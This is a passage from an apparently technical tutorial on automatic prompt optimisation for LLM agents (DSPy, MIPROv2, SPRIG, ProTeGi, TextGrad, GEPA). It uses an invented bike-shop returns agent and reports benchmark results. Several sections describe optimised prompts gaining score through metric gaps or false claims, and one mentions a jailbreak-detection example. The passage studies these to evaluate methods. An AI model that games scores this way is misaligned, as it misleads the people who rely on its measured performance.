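The instruction still doesn't specify whether the 30 days start at the order or at delivery. The first demonstration shows that they start at delivery, because a customer who ordered 36 days ago gets an approval. An optimiser that tunes instructions might have added "of delivery" to the rule instead.

By default, DSPy puts the instruction in the system prompt and the demonstrations in the messages after it, as if they were earlier exchanges. In Camassa and Shiller's experiment, French answers in the same position outweighed an instruction. A developer can save the compiled program as a plain-text file and read everything the optimiser produced.

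### Collecting demonstrations from successful runs

The model itself wrote the reasoning in the two demonstrations. DSPy collects such text by bootstrapping, which means running the program on training examples and keeping the runs that score well. The documentation page DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family* sets out the procedure:

1. Copy the program to act as a teacher, and put some labelled examples in its prompt. The developer can use a stronger model as the teacher.
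2. Take a training example and remove it from the teacher's own demonstrations, so that the teacher can't copy the answer.
3. Run the teacher on the example and score the result.
4. If the result passes, divide the trace into demonstrations, each with the input and output of one module.
5. Stop at four of these demonstrations per module, then fill the remaining places with plain labelled examples, up to 16 in total. Both limits are defaults.

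The shop needs only the right final decision for each request. If its program also wrote a search query, a successful run would supply an example of a query that nobody had labelled. The program doesn't have to be good at the task either. A program that succeeds on a tenth of the examples needs 40, on average, to produce four demonstrations.

Khattab and colleagues tested bootstrapping on school maths problems with GPT-3.5. A program that answered directly solved 24% of the development problems. Eight random question-and-answer pairs raised this to 33%, and bootstrapped demonstrations raised it to 44%. A second round, with the first compiled program as the teacher, reached 65%.

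They also compared bootstrapped reasoning with reasoning that people had written. On about 1,300 test problems, the program with human reasoning scored 72.4% and the program with bootstrapped reasoning scored 72.9%. The two are effectively tied, since each figure has a standard error of about 1.2 points, but nobody had to write out solutions for the second program. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, a `ReAct` agent scored 20% without demonstrations, 33% with human-written ones, 31% after one round of bootstrapping and 39% after two. These models are three years old, so the results are better evidence that the method works than of how much it would improve scores today.

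Luck can affect which runs pass, so `BootstrapFewShotWithRandomSearch` repeats the process with the training examples in different orders. It scores each resulting program, along with simple baselines such as the program without demonstrations, and keeps the best. If the developer doesn't supply a validation set, it scores them on the training examples, some of which are now in the prompts, so the winning score is likely to be too high.

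An unreliable metric does more damage when an optimiser also uses it to choose what goes into the prompt. If a judge model gives different verdicts on the same answer, some bad runs will pass and become examples for the agent to imitate.

### MIPROv2 and the size of the search

Bootstrapping does not change the instructions. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues introduced MIPRO, which chooses instructions and demonstrations together. DSPy includes the second version, MIPROv2, which works in three stages according to DSPy's documentation.

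MIPROv2 first bootstraps several sets of demonstrations for each module. A model then writes candidate instructions based on a summary of the training data, a summary of the program's code and some of the new demonstrations. It also gets a random tip, such as "be creative" or "be concise", so that the candidates differ. Finally, MIPROv2 searches for the best combination of instructions and demonstrations.

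The third stage is hard because the number of combinations grows so quickly. With 10 instructions and 10 demonstration sets, each module has 100 possible prompts. A program with three modules has

$$
(10\times 10)^{3}=1{,}000{,}000
$$

combinations. Running each one on 100 examples would take 100 million rollouts.

MIPROv2 tries only a few combinations, each on a small random batch of validation examples, 35 by default. After every five trials, it takes the combination with the best average so far and runs it on the whole validation set. Fifty trials with 100 validation examples take $50\times 35+10\times 100=2{,}750$ rollouts and cover 0.005% of the combinations.

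To pick the next combination, MIPROv2 uses a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that predicts how well an untested combination will score. The surrogate is a Tree-structured Parzen Estimator. It divides past trials into the best few and the rest, and favours choices $c$ with a high ratio

$$
\frac{\ell(c)}{g(c)}
$$

where $\ell(c)$ is the estimated frequency of the choice among the best trials and $g(c)$ is its estimated frequency among the rest. Suppose 20 trials are complete and the best five count as good. The table shows three of the ten instructions for one module. To avoid dividing by zero, the calculation adds one to every count.

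| Instruction | Among the best 5 | Among the other 15 | $\ell(c)/g(c)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number 4 | 3 | 1 | (4/15) ÷ (2/25) = 3.3 |
| Number 9 | 0 | 0 | (1/15) ÷ (1/25) = 1.7 |
| Number 7 | 0 | 3 | (1/15) ÷ (4/25) = 0.4 |

The search will probably use number 4 again, but it is also more likely to try number 9, which is untested, than number 7, which has done badly. The real estimator models choices jointly, so it can also learn that an instruction works well only with a certain demonstration set.

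Fifty trials can be enough because three modules, each with 10 instructions and 10 demonstration sets, give only 60 separate options. Each option appears in about five trials. If a good instruction for one module helps regardless of the other choices, those trials will tend to reveal it. The search may never try anything close to the best combination if the modules depend strongly on each other.

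Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested MIPRO on seven tasks. The small model Llama 3 8B ran the programs, and GPT-3.5 wrote the instructions in most experiments. The scores below are out of 100 on test examples, averaged over five runs. HotPotQA questions require two Wikipedia articles. In the version with extra rules, the format of the answer depends on whether it is a person, a date or something else.

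| Task | Not optimised | Instructions only | Demonstrations only | Both (MIPRO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles with negation | 69.1 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| HotPotQA | 36.1 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| HotPotQA with extra rules | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| Finding evidence for claims | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 39.0 |
| Classifying irises | 40.9 | 36.4 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
| Classifying irises, with a typo in the prompt | 32.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 68.7 |
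| Diagnosing heart disease | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

Optimising demonstrations raised scores more than optimising instructions on every task except HotPotQA with extra rules, where a few examples can't cover every answer format. Agents with many conditional policies resemble that task. MIPRO had the highest average score on five tasks, although its lead on ordinary HotPotQA was not statistically significant.

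Some of the largest gains may have little to do with the task itself. The heart disease question has two possible answers, so guessing should score about 50, yet the original program scored 26.8, probably because it gave many answers in a form that the metric didn't accept. The researchers had also accidentally misspelled the iris species "versicolor" as "versicolour", and the instruction search helped to correct the typo.

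On the version of the Iris task without the typo, MIPRO's prompts scored 98.4 on the training examples and 88.6 on the test examples. Optimising demonstrations alone gave 95.2 on the training examples and 94.1 on the test examples, so MIPRO's wider search overfitted to the training examples.

MIPRO writes all its instructions before the search begins, so the scores it collects during the search can't improve their wording. OPRO can improve the wording as it goes, because it writes new instructions using the scores of earlier ones. In the same experiments, a version of OPRO that gave each module the whole program's score beat MIPRO's instruction-only search on two of three tasks and came close on the third. Neither method was consistently better.

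### What DSPy contains now

The current release of DSPy is 3.5.0. An index of DSPy's documentation from April 2026, before that release, lists these optimisers:

| What changes | Optimiser | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | LabeledFewShot | Picks labelled examples without running the model |
| | BootstrapFewShot | Keeps successful runs |
| | BootstrapFewShotWithRandomSearch | Bootstraps many times and keeps the best result |
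| | KNNFewShot | Finds the training examples most similar to each new input |
| Instructions | COPRO | Rewrites instructions and keeps changes that raise the score |
| | GEPA | Has a model read feedback on failures |
| Both | MIPROv2 | Searches combinations with a surrogate |
| | SIMBA | Adds a demonstration or a rule at each step |
| | InferRules | Bootstraps, then has a model derive written rules from the demonstrations |
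| Model weights | BootstrapFinetune | Trains the model on successful runs |
| Whole programs | BetterTogether | Runs several optimisers in sequence |
| | Ensemble | Combines the outputs of several programs |

With KNNFewShot, the demonstrations differ from one input to the next, so there is no single finished prompt for anyone to review.

DSPy's guide recommends `BootstrapFewShot` for about ten examples, its random-search version for 50 or more, and MIPROv2 for 200 or more if the developer can run at least 40 trials. A typical run costs about $2 and takes ten minutes, though larger ones can cost tens of dollars. DSPy's maintainers suggest using 20% of the examples for training and 80% for validation, the reverse of common practice with neural networks. A few good runs are enough to fill a prompt, but it takes many examples to tell which of two similar prompts is better. The bicycle shop has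 200 requests outside its test set, so 40 would supply demonstrations and 160 would help to choose between prompts.

According to the documentation of LangWatch, a company that sells software for testing agents, the instructions of a `ReAct` program contain the agent's tool descriptions. MIPROv2, COPRO, GEPA and SIMBA can therefore rewrite those descriptions. A developer who wants to keep a warning such as "use only after finding the order" has to check that it is still there after compilation.

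### SPRIG: one system prompt for many tasks

DSPy tunes a program to one task, whereas *SPRIG* (Zhang, Ergen and colleagues, 2026) searches for a general system prompt that would help a model with many kinds of question. Its optimiser is an evolutionary search, like EvoPrompt, but it mostly rearranges whole sentences, called components.

They collected 300 components from earlier research, in nine categories such as roles, styles, emotional appeals and advice on reasoning. They then used GPT-4o to expand the collection to 9,000. Testing thousands of prompts on dozens of benchmarks in every round would have been too slow, so they scored 10,000 random combinations once and trained a small model to predict which of two prompts would do better. Its rankings of new prompts were far from exact, with a correlation of about 0.6 with the real ones, but good enough to discard weak candidates.

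The search keeps a population of 9,000 prompts and runs for 25 rounds. In each round, SPRIG does the following:

1. Rank the prompts with the small model and drop the bottom half.
2. Refill the population by changing the top tenth. Usually this means mixing the components of two prompts, but SPRIG can also add, delete, swap, merge or rephrase components.
3. Test 100 random prompts on 42 real benchmarks.
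4. Train the small model further on the new scores.

At the end, the researchers picked the prompt with the highest validation score separately for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo and Qwen2.5 7B. One search took about 20 hours on four graphics processors.

The table shows average scores on unseen questions from the same 42 benchmarks. ProTeGi is an older optimiser that tunes a separate prompt for each task after a model has summarised the errors.

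| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| Blank system prompt, simple task description | 52.3 |
| "Let's think step by step" as the system prompt | 59.7 |
| SPRIG's system prompt | 62.9 |
| ProTeGi's prompt for each task | 65.4 |
| SPRIG and ProTeGi together | 67.1 |

SPRIG scores 10.6 points higher than a blank prompt, but a single well-known sentence accounts for 7.4 of those points. The remaining 3.2 points are statistically significant. The gain from adding SPRIG to ProTeGi falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053). Maths and reasoning improved most, while answers to questions about stored knowledge hardly improved.

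The winning prompts are short and plain. The one for Llama has two sentences that both tell the model to break the problem into parts. Roles such as "You are a mathematician" survived less often than chance would predict, although many hand-written prompts open with one. Roles have other uses, such as telling an agent which shop it serves, that these benchmarks didn't measure.

Zhang and colleagues state in their abstract that the prompts generalise across model families. Their detailed results are weaker. This table gives the gain over a blank system prompt, in points:

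| Model | Prompt optimised for it | Prompts optimised for the other two | "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 4 and 3 | 4 |
| Mistral Nemo | 12 | 6 and 1 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 9 and 10 | 12 |

No borrowed prompt beat the single sentence. On models of 70 billion parameters or more from the same three families, SPRIG's prompts alone gave no significant gain, while combining them with ProTeGi's gave a gain of 1.6 points. The English system prompts transferred better to other languages, significantly improving results on four of five multilingual benchmarks, none of which SPRIG had used in its search.

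Newer models would probably gain less from SPRIG's prompts, which consist mostly of requests to reason step by step. Many current models do this without being asked. The experiments also used single questions, so they don't show how such a general prompt affects an agent with tools.

### What a score leaves out

SPRIG's prompt for Qwen begins "Ask clarifying questions if the problem statement is ambiguous", but nobody was there to answer such questions during the benchmarks. The sentence may have helped indirectly, or it may have been kept because the sentences next to it were good. We can't tell which from the score, because it measures the whole prompt. In the returns agent, the same sentence could make the model question customers who had already explained the problem.

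A correct decision also earns the same score whatever the reasoning behind it. Suppose the returns agent counts the 30 days from the order instead of from delivery, and this changes only five decisions in every 100. Its score falls by about five points, roughly the standard error on 100 examples. Most of the runs that pass still contain the wrong rule in their reasoning, and bootstrapping can copy that reasoning into the prompt as an example to follow.

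Khattab and colleagues found that one of their prompts scored higher because of a gap in the metric. Their direct-answer program for maths problems was supposed to output only an answer, but the metric read the last number in the output, and the bootstrapped demonstrations put reasoning before the answer in the answer field. This did no harm in a test, but it would have broken software that expected a bare number in that field.

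A search also can't select a rule that none of its candidates contains. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues started the heart disease program with a simple instruction that gave no diagnostic criteria, and their instruction search found none that helped. For the task with extra rules, they wrote the rules into the seed prompt themselves, because their optimisers could not yet infer all of a task's rules from examples.

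The trace often contains the information that the score leaves out. Suppose the returns agent fails on two requests. In the first, the order search timed out and the agent guessed. In the second, the agent counted from the wrong date. Both runs score 0, so an optimiser that uses only scores has to keep trying new wordings until the score rises. The first trace contains the timeout message and the second contains the date the agent used, so a person who read them would know within a minute that only the second failure calls for a clearer rule about dates.

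## Optimisers that read the agent's failures

A reflective optimiser gives such traces to a model. The model reads what the agent did on a few tasks and what was wrong with the result, then rewrites the prompt based on its diagnosis. The optimiser still uses a score to decide whether to keep the new wording.

### ProTeGi and TextGrad

ProTeGi, the per-task optimiser that SPRIG's authors used for comparison, was an early method of this kind. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, set out one round as follows:

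1. Run the current prompt on 64 training examples and collect the mistakes.
2. Give a model four mistakes at a time and ask for "reasons why the prompt could have gotten these examples wrong".
3. For each reason, have the model edit the prompt to fix the problem.
4. Have the model paraphrase each edit twice.
5. Score a random selection of the new prompts and carry the best four into the next round.

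Keeping the best few candidates in each round is called beam search. In the last step, ProTeGi saves rollouts by testing prompts on more examples if they are doing well or have hardly been tried.

Pryzant and colleagues tested ProTeGi with GPT-3.5 on four yes-or-no tasks, such as detecting hate speech. Its prompts scored 15.3% higher on average than the starting prompts and 3.9% higher than those found by a search like APE's. Scores peaked after about three rounds.

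The criticism can be wrong. In one example, a prompt for detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past an AI system's protections, failed to catch a user who asked about child grooming techniques "for my school project". The model criticised the prompt for focusing too narrowly on jailbreaks, and the edited prompt was for detecting messages related to child grooming, which is a different task. ProTeGi relies on the scoring step to remove edits like this.

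*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to programs with several steps. It starts from a criticism of the final output and works backwards. Suppose the returns agent declines a return because it counted 30 days from the order date. One model call criticises the decision for using the wrong date. A second call reads the criticism and the prompt, and explains that the prompt doesn't specify when the 30 days start. A third call rewrites the prompt. In a longer program, the criticism passes back through each earlier step in the same way, and a prompt used in several places receives a criticism from each.

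In TextGrad's prompt experiments, GPT-4o wrote the criticisms and GPT-3.5 did the tasks. TextGrad kept a new prompt only if it scored better on validation examples. On an object-counting task, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9%, compared with 84.9% for DSPy's bootstrapped demonstrations. On school maths problems, TextGrad and DSPy both reached 81.1%, up from 72.9%.

### Why the "gradient" is an analogy

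Both methods call the written criticism a gradient. In calculus, a gradient is a set of numbers that give the effect of small changes. If the derivative of the error with respect to some weight is 2, lowering the weight by 0.01 lowers the error by about 0.02. The chain rule gives the derivative for an earlier step by multiplying the derivatives of the steps after it.

Unlike a numerical gradient, a written criticism contains no quantity that can be subtracted from a prompt, and it doesn't guarantee that a small enough change will help. TextGrad replaces the multiplication in the chain rule with another model call, which may misinterpret the criticism it receives. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe gradients as "a metaphor for textual feedback".

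The metaphor still implies predictions, and *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The test tasks were science questions, arithmetic with invented operators, and Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is telling the truth.

Melcer and colleagues found little evidence that criticism works like a gradient. When they replaced the correct answers in training with wrong ones, which should ruin the prompt if it did, test accuracy did not drop significantly on any of the three tasks. Long training on few examples should also cause overfitting, and yet training accuracy after ten passes through 30 examples was about the same as after the first. The chain of criticisms did significantly better than a single request to rewrite the prompt in only one of six comparisons.

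These tests could miss small effects. With 30 runs per setting, each test had roughly a 79% chance of detecting a large difference, and the settings that included a validation step had only five runs. But a true gradient computed from wrong answers should do a lot of damage, so the results are good evidence against taking the term "gradient" literally.

Melcer and colleagues think these optimisers mostly learn general advice, such as to reason step by step or keep answers short enough to finish. Such advice is the same whether the training answers are right or wrong. On two of the three tasks, however, criticism based on the training examples worked better than a plain request to improve the prompt.

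One of Melcer and colleagues' best prompts for Web of Lies falsely claimed that "These puzzles are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers", although "unknown" is sometimes correct. They traced the sentence to a model that had misjudged one puzzle while criticising the answers. The sentence raised accuracy because Claude had been answering "unknown" far too often. More truthful wording, such as advice to try several approaches first, worked less well because Claude still gave up early. A higher score therefore does not prove that the diagnosis behind the change was correct.

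### How GEPA works

The best-known reflective optimiser today is GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), which is part of DSPy. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. Several of them also worked on DSPy and MIPRO.

GEPA needs a feedback function that returns text as well as a score. The metric already produces much of this text. For example, a program that checks code produces error messages before it reduces them to a score of 0. For questions that require several Wikipedia articles, the feedback lists the articles the agent has not found yet. People can also write comments on training examples for GEPA to use.

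Suppose the returns agent has two modules, each with its own prompt. One writes the order search and the other decides on the return. GEPA would improve the prompts like this:

1. **Split the data.** The shop's 100 training requests supply feedback, and its 100 validation requests serve only to compare prompts.
2. **Score the seed.** GEPA runs the agent with its original prompts on all 100 validation requests and stores every score separately.
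3. **Pick a candidate.** A candidate is a full set of prompts, one for each module. At the start there is only the seed.
4. **Pick a module.** GEPA takes the modules in turn. This time it picks the search module.
5. **Run a minibatch.** The agent handles three requests drawn from the training set.
6. **Collect traces and feedback.** In one trace, the customer mistyped the order number and the search returned nothing. The feedback adds that the order was on file under the customer's email address.
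7. **Rewrite the prompt.** A model reads the search prompt, the three traces, the scores and the feedback. It adds "If the order number gives no result, search by email address."
8. **Test the change.** The agent handles the same three requests with the new prompt. If the average score doesn't rise, GEPA discards the rewrite and returns to step 3.
9. **Score the survivor.** If the score does rise, the new candidate joins the pool, and GEPA runs it on all 100 validation requests.

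GEPA repeats steps 3 to 9 until the budget runs out, then returns the candidate with the highest average validation score. A successful rewrite can become the starting point for another, so lessons accumulate over generations.

In step 7, the model receives a meta-prompt with directions to "Identify all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and put it in the new instruction. The stated reason is that the agent may not have this information later. The meta-prompt also calls for any general strategy that worked. Collecting facts this way is one reason GEPA's prompts grow long and specific.

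Validation uses most of the rollouts. With the shop's budget of 2,000, scoring the seed takes 100. Each accepted rewrite takes another 106, with three before the change, three after it and 100 for validation. The budget therefore covers at most 17 accepted rewrites, even if every one passes the test in step 8. Validation would then use 1,800 rollouts, and the rewriting model would read the traces of only 51.

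### Choosing which candidate to improve

In step 3, GEPA considers which candidate does best on each validation example, rather than simply choosing the one with the highest average. Choosing the highest average is called greedy selection, and it can get stuck. If nothing the model tries improves on the leading prompt, the search uses up its budget on that prompt.

Take three candidates and three tasks:

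| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

The best score on every task is 1. A and C both reach it on task 1, only A does on task 2, and only B does on task 3. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. A dominates C, because it matches C on tasks 1 and 3 and beats it on task 2, so GEPA removes C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so both are on the Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates.

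GEPA then draws a candidate at random, in proportion to the number of tasks on which it has the best score. If $f(k)$ is that number for candidate $k$,

$$
P(k)=\frac{f(k)}{\sum_j f(j)},\qquad P(A)=\frac{2}{2+1}=\frac{2}{3},\qquad P(B)=\frac{1}{2+1}=\frac{1}{3}.
$$

Greedy selection would pick A every time. B has the same average as C, but it solves a task that no other candidate can. If task 3 is a return of wheels worth €310, B's prompt may contain a rule about expensive orders that A's prompt lacks. GEPA will build on B's prompt a third of the time.

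Each of these scores comes from a single run, so B may also have solved task 3 by luck. GEPA would then use some of its budget on a weak prompt. The random draw limits this waste because it rarely picks a candidate that leads on only one task out of many.

An optional merge step combines two candidates that share an ancestor but have since improved in different modules. If one has a better search prompt and the other has a better decision prompt, the merged candidate contains both.

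Agrawal and colleagues tested the selection rule by keeping the rest of GEPA fixed. On four benchmarks with the small model Qwen3 8B, the average gains over the seed were:

| Selection | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 48.84 | |
| Beam search with four candidates, as in ProTeGi | 53.95 | +5.11 |
| Greedy, similar to TextGrad | 54.89 | +6.05 |
| Pareto | 61.28 | +12.44 |

About half of GEPA's gain on these tasks therefore depends on how it chooses which prompts to improve. With greedy selection, it scores slightly below MIPROv2, which averages 55.1 on the same four benchmarks without reading traces of failures. Reading failures beat MIPROv2's search over scores only when Agrawal and colleagues also changed the selection method.

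### Results on six benchmarks

The full comparison included reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, not its prompts. Agrawal and colleagues used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which runs the model several times on the same task and makes the better outputs more likely. They gave GRPO 24,000 rollouts per benchmark and GEPA between 1,839 and 7,051, about as many as MIPROv2 had.

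These are the test scores for Qwen3 8B:

| Benchmark | Untuned | MIPROv2 | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA with merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | 42.33 | 55.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 64.33 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.90 | 36.22 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 28.23 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.33 | 47.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 51.67 |
| PUPA (answering without leaking private data) | 80.82 | 81.55 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 86.26 |
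| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.33 | 20.00 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 32.00 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 46.60 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 51.95 |
| Average | 45.23 | 47.84 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 52.40 |

GEPA's gains were largest where the feedback included something specific, such as a missing article. They were smallest on IFBench, which tests kinds of instructions that don't appear in the training data.

GRPO scored higher on AIME, 38% against 32%. The test has only 30 questions, each asked five times, so the gap is nine answers out of 150. The result is still plausible, because a prompt can describe how to approach a maths problem but can't give the model much new skill.

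With Qwen, merge lowered the IFBench score to 28.23, more than eight points below the untuned prompt, and also lowered the score on PUPA. With the other model in the study, GPT-4.1 Mini, merge raised the average from 65.22 to 66.36. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that they used merge at the wrong times with Qwen, before separate lines of descent had developed differently, but they didn't test this. The two maths benchmarks each use a single prompt, so there was nothing to merge.

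On GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA averaged 65.22, compared with 53.03 for the untuned prompts, 58.67 for MIPROv2 and 59.14 for TextGrad. All the GEPA runs on this model cost $86 in total. GEPA's prompts were also up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's because they contained no demonstrations.

That reverses the 2024 finding by Opsahl-Ong and colleagues that demonstrations usually helped more than instructions. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the change partly to newer models, which are better at following long instructions and diagnosing mistakes.

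The paper's claim that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO is based only on the rollouts GEPA used before it found its best prompt. On IFBench, that took 678 rollouts, compared with GRPO's 24,000. The whole search used 3,593, and a user couldn't have known after 678 that no better prompt would follow. Across the six benchmarks, GEPA's full budget was about a sixth of GRPO's. Researchers also often give GRPO hundreds of thousands of rollouts, so the comparison mainly favours GEPA for teams that can't run that many.

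Both were small models from 2025. Much stronger models are available now, and they may already do, without being told, some of what GEPA's instructions had to spell out.

### A prompt before and after

One HotpotQA module writes a second search query after the program has summarised the results of the first. Its seed prompt was a single line that DSPy could generate from the field names:

> Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query.

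GEPA's version for GPT-4.1 Mini runs to most of a page. The excerpts below come from different parts of it.

| Excerpt | What it adds |
|---|---|
| "Your generated query aims to find the *missing pieces* of information" | The purpose of the second search, which the seed left out |
| "Avoid merely paraphrasing the original question or restating known facts" | A correction of a common mistake |
| "Madeira archipelago population in 2011" | A sample query for a case where the first search found only one small parish |

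The first two additions would help with almost any question of this type. The Madeira query probably comes from a training question and is of little use for most others, although it illustrates the rule about looking for a wider region. A developer can read the additions and delete anything that looks accidental.

With GEPA's prompts for all its modules, the program's score on HotpotQA rose from 38 to 69. The seed prompt gave the model almost no guidance, so a person who spent an hour writing a proper prompt would also get part of that gain. Agrawal and colleagues did not include a carefully hand-written prompt in the comparison.

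### What the reflecting model should read

GEPA draws its three training examples at random. If the agent succeeds on 70% of requests, it will succeed on all three about 34% of the time ($0.7^3$), leaving no failures to correct in those cases. Several studies from autumn 2026 examined whether choosing evidence more carefully leads to better prompts.

*What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) compared nine strategies on five benchmarks in a search modelled on GEPA. Qwen3.5-9B did the tasks and wrote the new prompts. In each of 20 rounds, the model used one prompt to answer 20 training questions, then wrote five rewrites of that prompt, usually each from a different group of three answers. In most strategies, a rewrite went on to full validation only if it beat its parent on three questions.

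The table gives average test gains in percentage points for six of the strategies. The last column, calculated from the published scores, leaves out LiveBench-Math.

| What the model reads before it rewrites | All five benchmarks | Without LiveBench-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Failures only | +8.0 | +1.5 |
| A balanced mix of failures and successes | +7.5 | +2.3 |
| No examples and random examples, in alternate rounds | +5.2 | +3.3 |
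| No examples, but each rewrite must pass the three-question test | +4.5 | +2.5 |
| Random examples | +3.6 | +1.2 |
| No examples and no three-question test | +1.4 | 0.0 |

Using failures alone gave the largest average gain, but almost all of it came from one set of maths problems, where accuracy rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. Without that set, using failures alone ranks fourth of the six. The low starting score may explain much of that rise. In a later study by the same researchers, the same model started at 53.3% on a different selection of LiveBench-Math problems, and no method raised its score above 57%.

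No strategy was best on every benchmark. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, all eight strategies that changed the prompt raised the validation score and lowered the test score. Zhou and Cheng ran each search only once, so small differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

The comparison supports part of what Melcer and colleagues proposed. A model that read no examples could still write useful prompts, provided they were tested afterwards. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from general advice, which a model can produce from a description of the task.

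Zhou and Cheng also tested an instruction to record facts about the subject, like the one in GEPA's meta-prompt. Compared with a ban on such facts, scores were 6.2 points higher on HotpotQA, 2.2 points lower on olympiad maths and 0.9 points higher on average. Recording facts is probably worthwhile for the returns agent, because its job depends on one shop's rules.

*AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) makes a smaller change. It keeps two of GEPA's three examples and may replace the third with one that targets a known weakness. If the returns agent kept failing on expensive orders and the random draw contained none, AdaGEPA would swap one in. It identifies the weakness from scores that GEPA has already stored, so it needs no extra model calls.

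Their clearest result came from a benchmark in which an agent has to track what a user wants during a conversation. On new dialogues about familiar services, AdaGEPA's prompts got every detail right in 31.2% of cases after half the budget, compared with 23.5% for GEPA's prompts after the full budget. Both figures are averages over five pairs of searches.

A repeat with ten pairs gave weaker results. AdaGEPA was still ahead at the halfway point, but by the end its lead on familiar services had shrunk to about two points, and GEPA was slightly ahead on unfamiliar ones. Replacing the third example at random gave no benefit, so the targeting seems to matter. Targeting mainly helps find good prompts sooner, which is most useful to a team that can't run a long search.

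### How much of the budget to spend on validation

The test on three examples takes little compute but is unreliable. Suppose a rewrite makes no real difference and the agent succeeds on 70% of requests with either prompt. GEPA asks for a rewrite only when the old prompt has failed at least one of the three requests, so the old prompt's score tends to be below its average by chance. If every run is independent, the new prompt has about a 50% chance of scoring higher on the same three requests.

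In real searches, passing the three-example test was weak evidence that a rewrite was better. Chen and colleagues examined 458 rewrites that had passed, from 60 searches with GEPA and several variants. On the full validation set, 233 beat the prompt they came from, 54 tied with it and 171 did worse. A rewrite's gain on the three examples was almost unrelated to its gain on the full set, with a correlation of 0.08.

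GEPA deals with this by validating every rewrite that passes the three-example test, which takes a lot of compute. *Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) tries validating fewer prompts and generating a wider variety. Its method first builds a pool of 100 prompts using only the three-example test. Any rewrite that passes can immediately be used to write others. Once the pool is full, the method stops writing prompts, runs 20 of them on the full validation set and returns the one with the highest score.

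They tried two ways to choose the 20. One takes the seed prompt and 19 others at random. The other uses a small neural network to predict each prompt's score from its text, and also favours prompts unlike those it has already validated. The average test scores on five benchmarks were:

| Method | Full validations | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned prompt | | 19.41 | 41.38 |
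| MIPROv2 | | 22.57 | 40.86 |
| GEPA | 30 | 21.29 | 43.02 |
| Pool of 100, random choice | 20 | 21.96 | 45.15 |
| Pool of 100, predicted choice | 20 | 22.80 | 45.68 |

With 300 validation examples, 20 validations take 6,000 rollouts and GEPA's 30 take 9,000. Building the pool takes about 1,200 more if half the rewrites pass, plus the model calls that write the prompts. Zhou and Cheng did not give the methods equal total budgets. In a separate timing test that gave each method 20 validations, theirs was faster than GEPA in eight of ten cases.

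The predictor beat random choice in five of the ten combinations of model and benchmark and lost in the other five. Most of the advantage over GEPA therefore seems to come from the larger pool. The shop could likewise write many candidate prompts and use the 100 validation requests to test only a random sample of them.

GEPA did worse in this study than in its original paper, where it beat the untuned prompt on every benchmark with both models. Here it scored below the untuned prompt in five of ten cases. Three of the shortfalls were between 0.2 and 1.2 points. The largest was on a set of hard reasoning puzzles, where Qwen's score fell from 25.2 to 21.1. These figures come from researchers with a rival method, and each is the result of a single search. Even so, they give teams that run GEPA a reason to include the original prompt in the final test and keep it if it scores higher.

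## Instructions written by models

Optimisers such as GEPA test each new wording on examples before keeping it. Models also write instructions without this testing, sometimes while the agent is running. The table sorts the main practices by when the model writes and what happens before the text takes effect.

| Practice | When the model writes | Check before the text takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a prompt from a description | Once, before the agent goes into use | The developer can read the draft |
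| Briefing a sub-agent | During a task | Usually none |
| Revising an agent's own instructions | After a task or a batch of tasks | Another model call, or a score |
| Rewriting the prompt, tools and workflow together | Between rounds of testing | A reviewing model, or none until the next round of tests |

### Drafting a prompt from a description

To draft a prompt, a model needs a meta-prompt and some facts about the task. *MAS-PromptBench* (Bai and Shi, 2026) prints the meta-prompt that produced the starting prompts for its teams of agents. It tells the model to write the system prompt for one agent in a team. The model also receives the benchmark, the metric, the team's workflow and message format, and the agent's role and neighbours. Its draft has to cover four points, and the right-hand column shows an invented example for the bicycle shop's agent that inspects photographs of damaged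 parts.

| What the draft must define | Draft for the photo inspector |
|---|---|
| The agent's responsibility | You check photographs of parts that customers report as damaged. |
| The procedure it follows | Identify the part, look for the reported damage, then look for signs of use. |
| What it sends to other agents | Send the returns agent one sentence on the damage and one on signs of use. |
| The form of the final output | End with "damaged", "not damaged" or "unclear". |

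The meta-prompt forbids changes to the tools, the number of agents and the way the team combines its answers. Without this rule, the model might write an instruction for the inspector to consult a warranty agent that the shop doesn't have.

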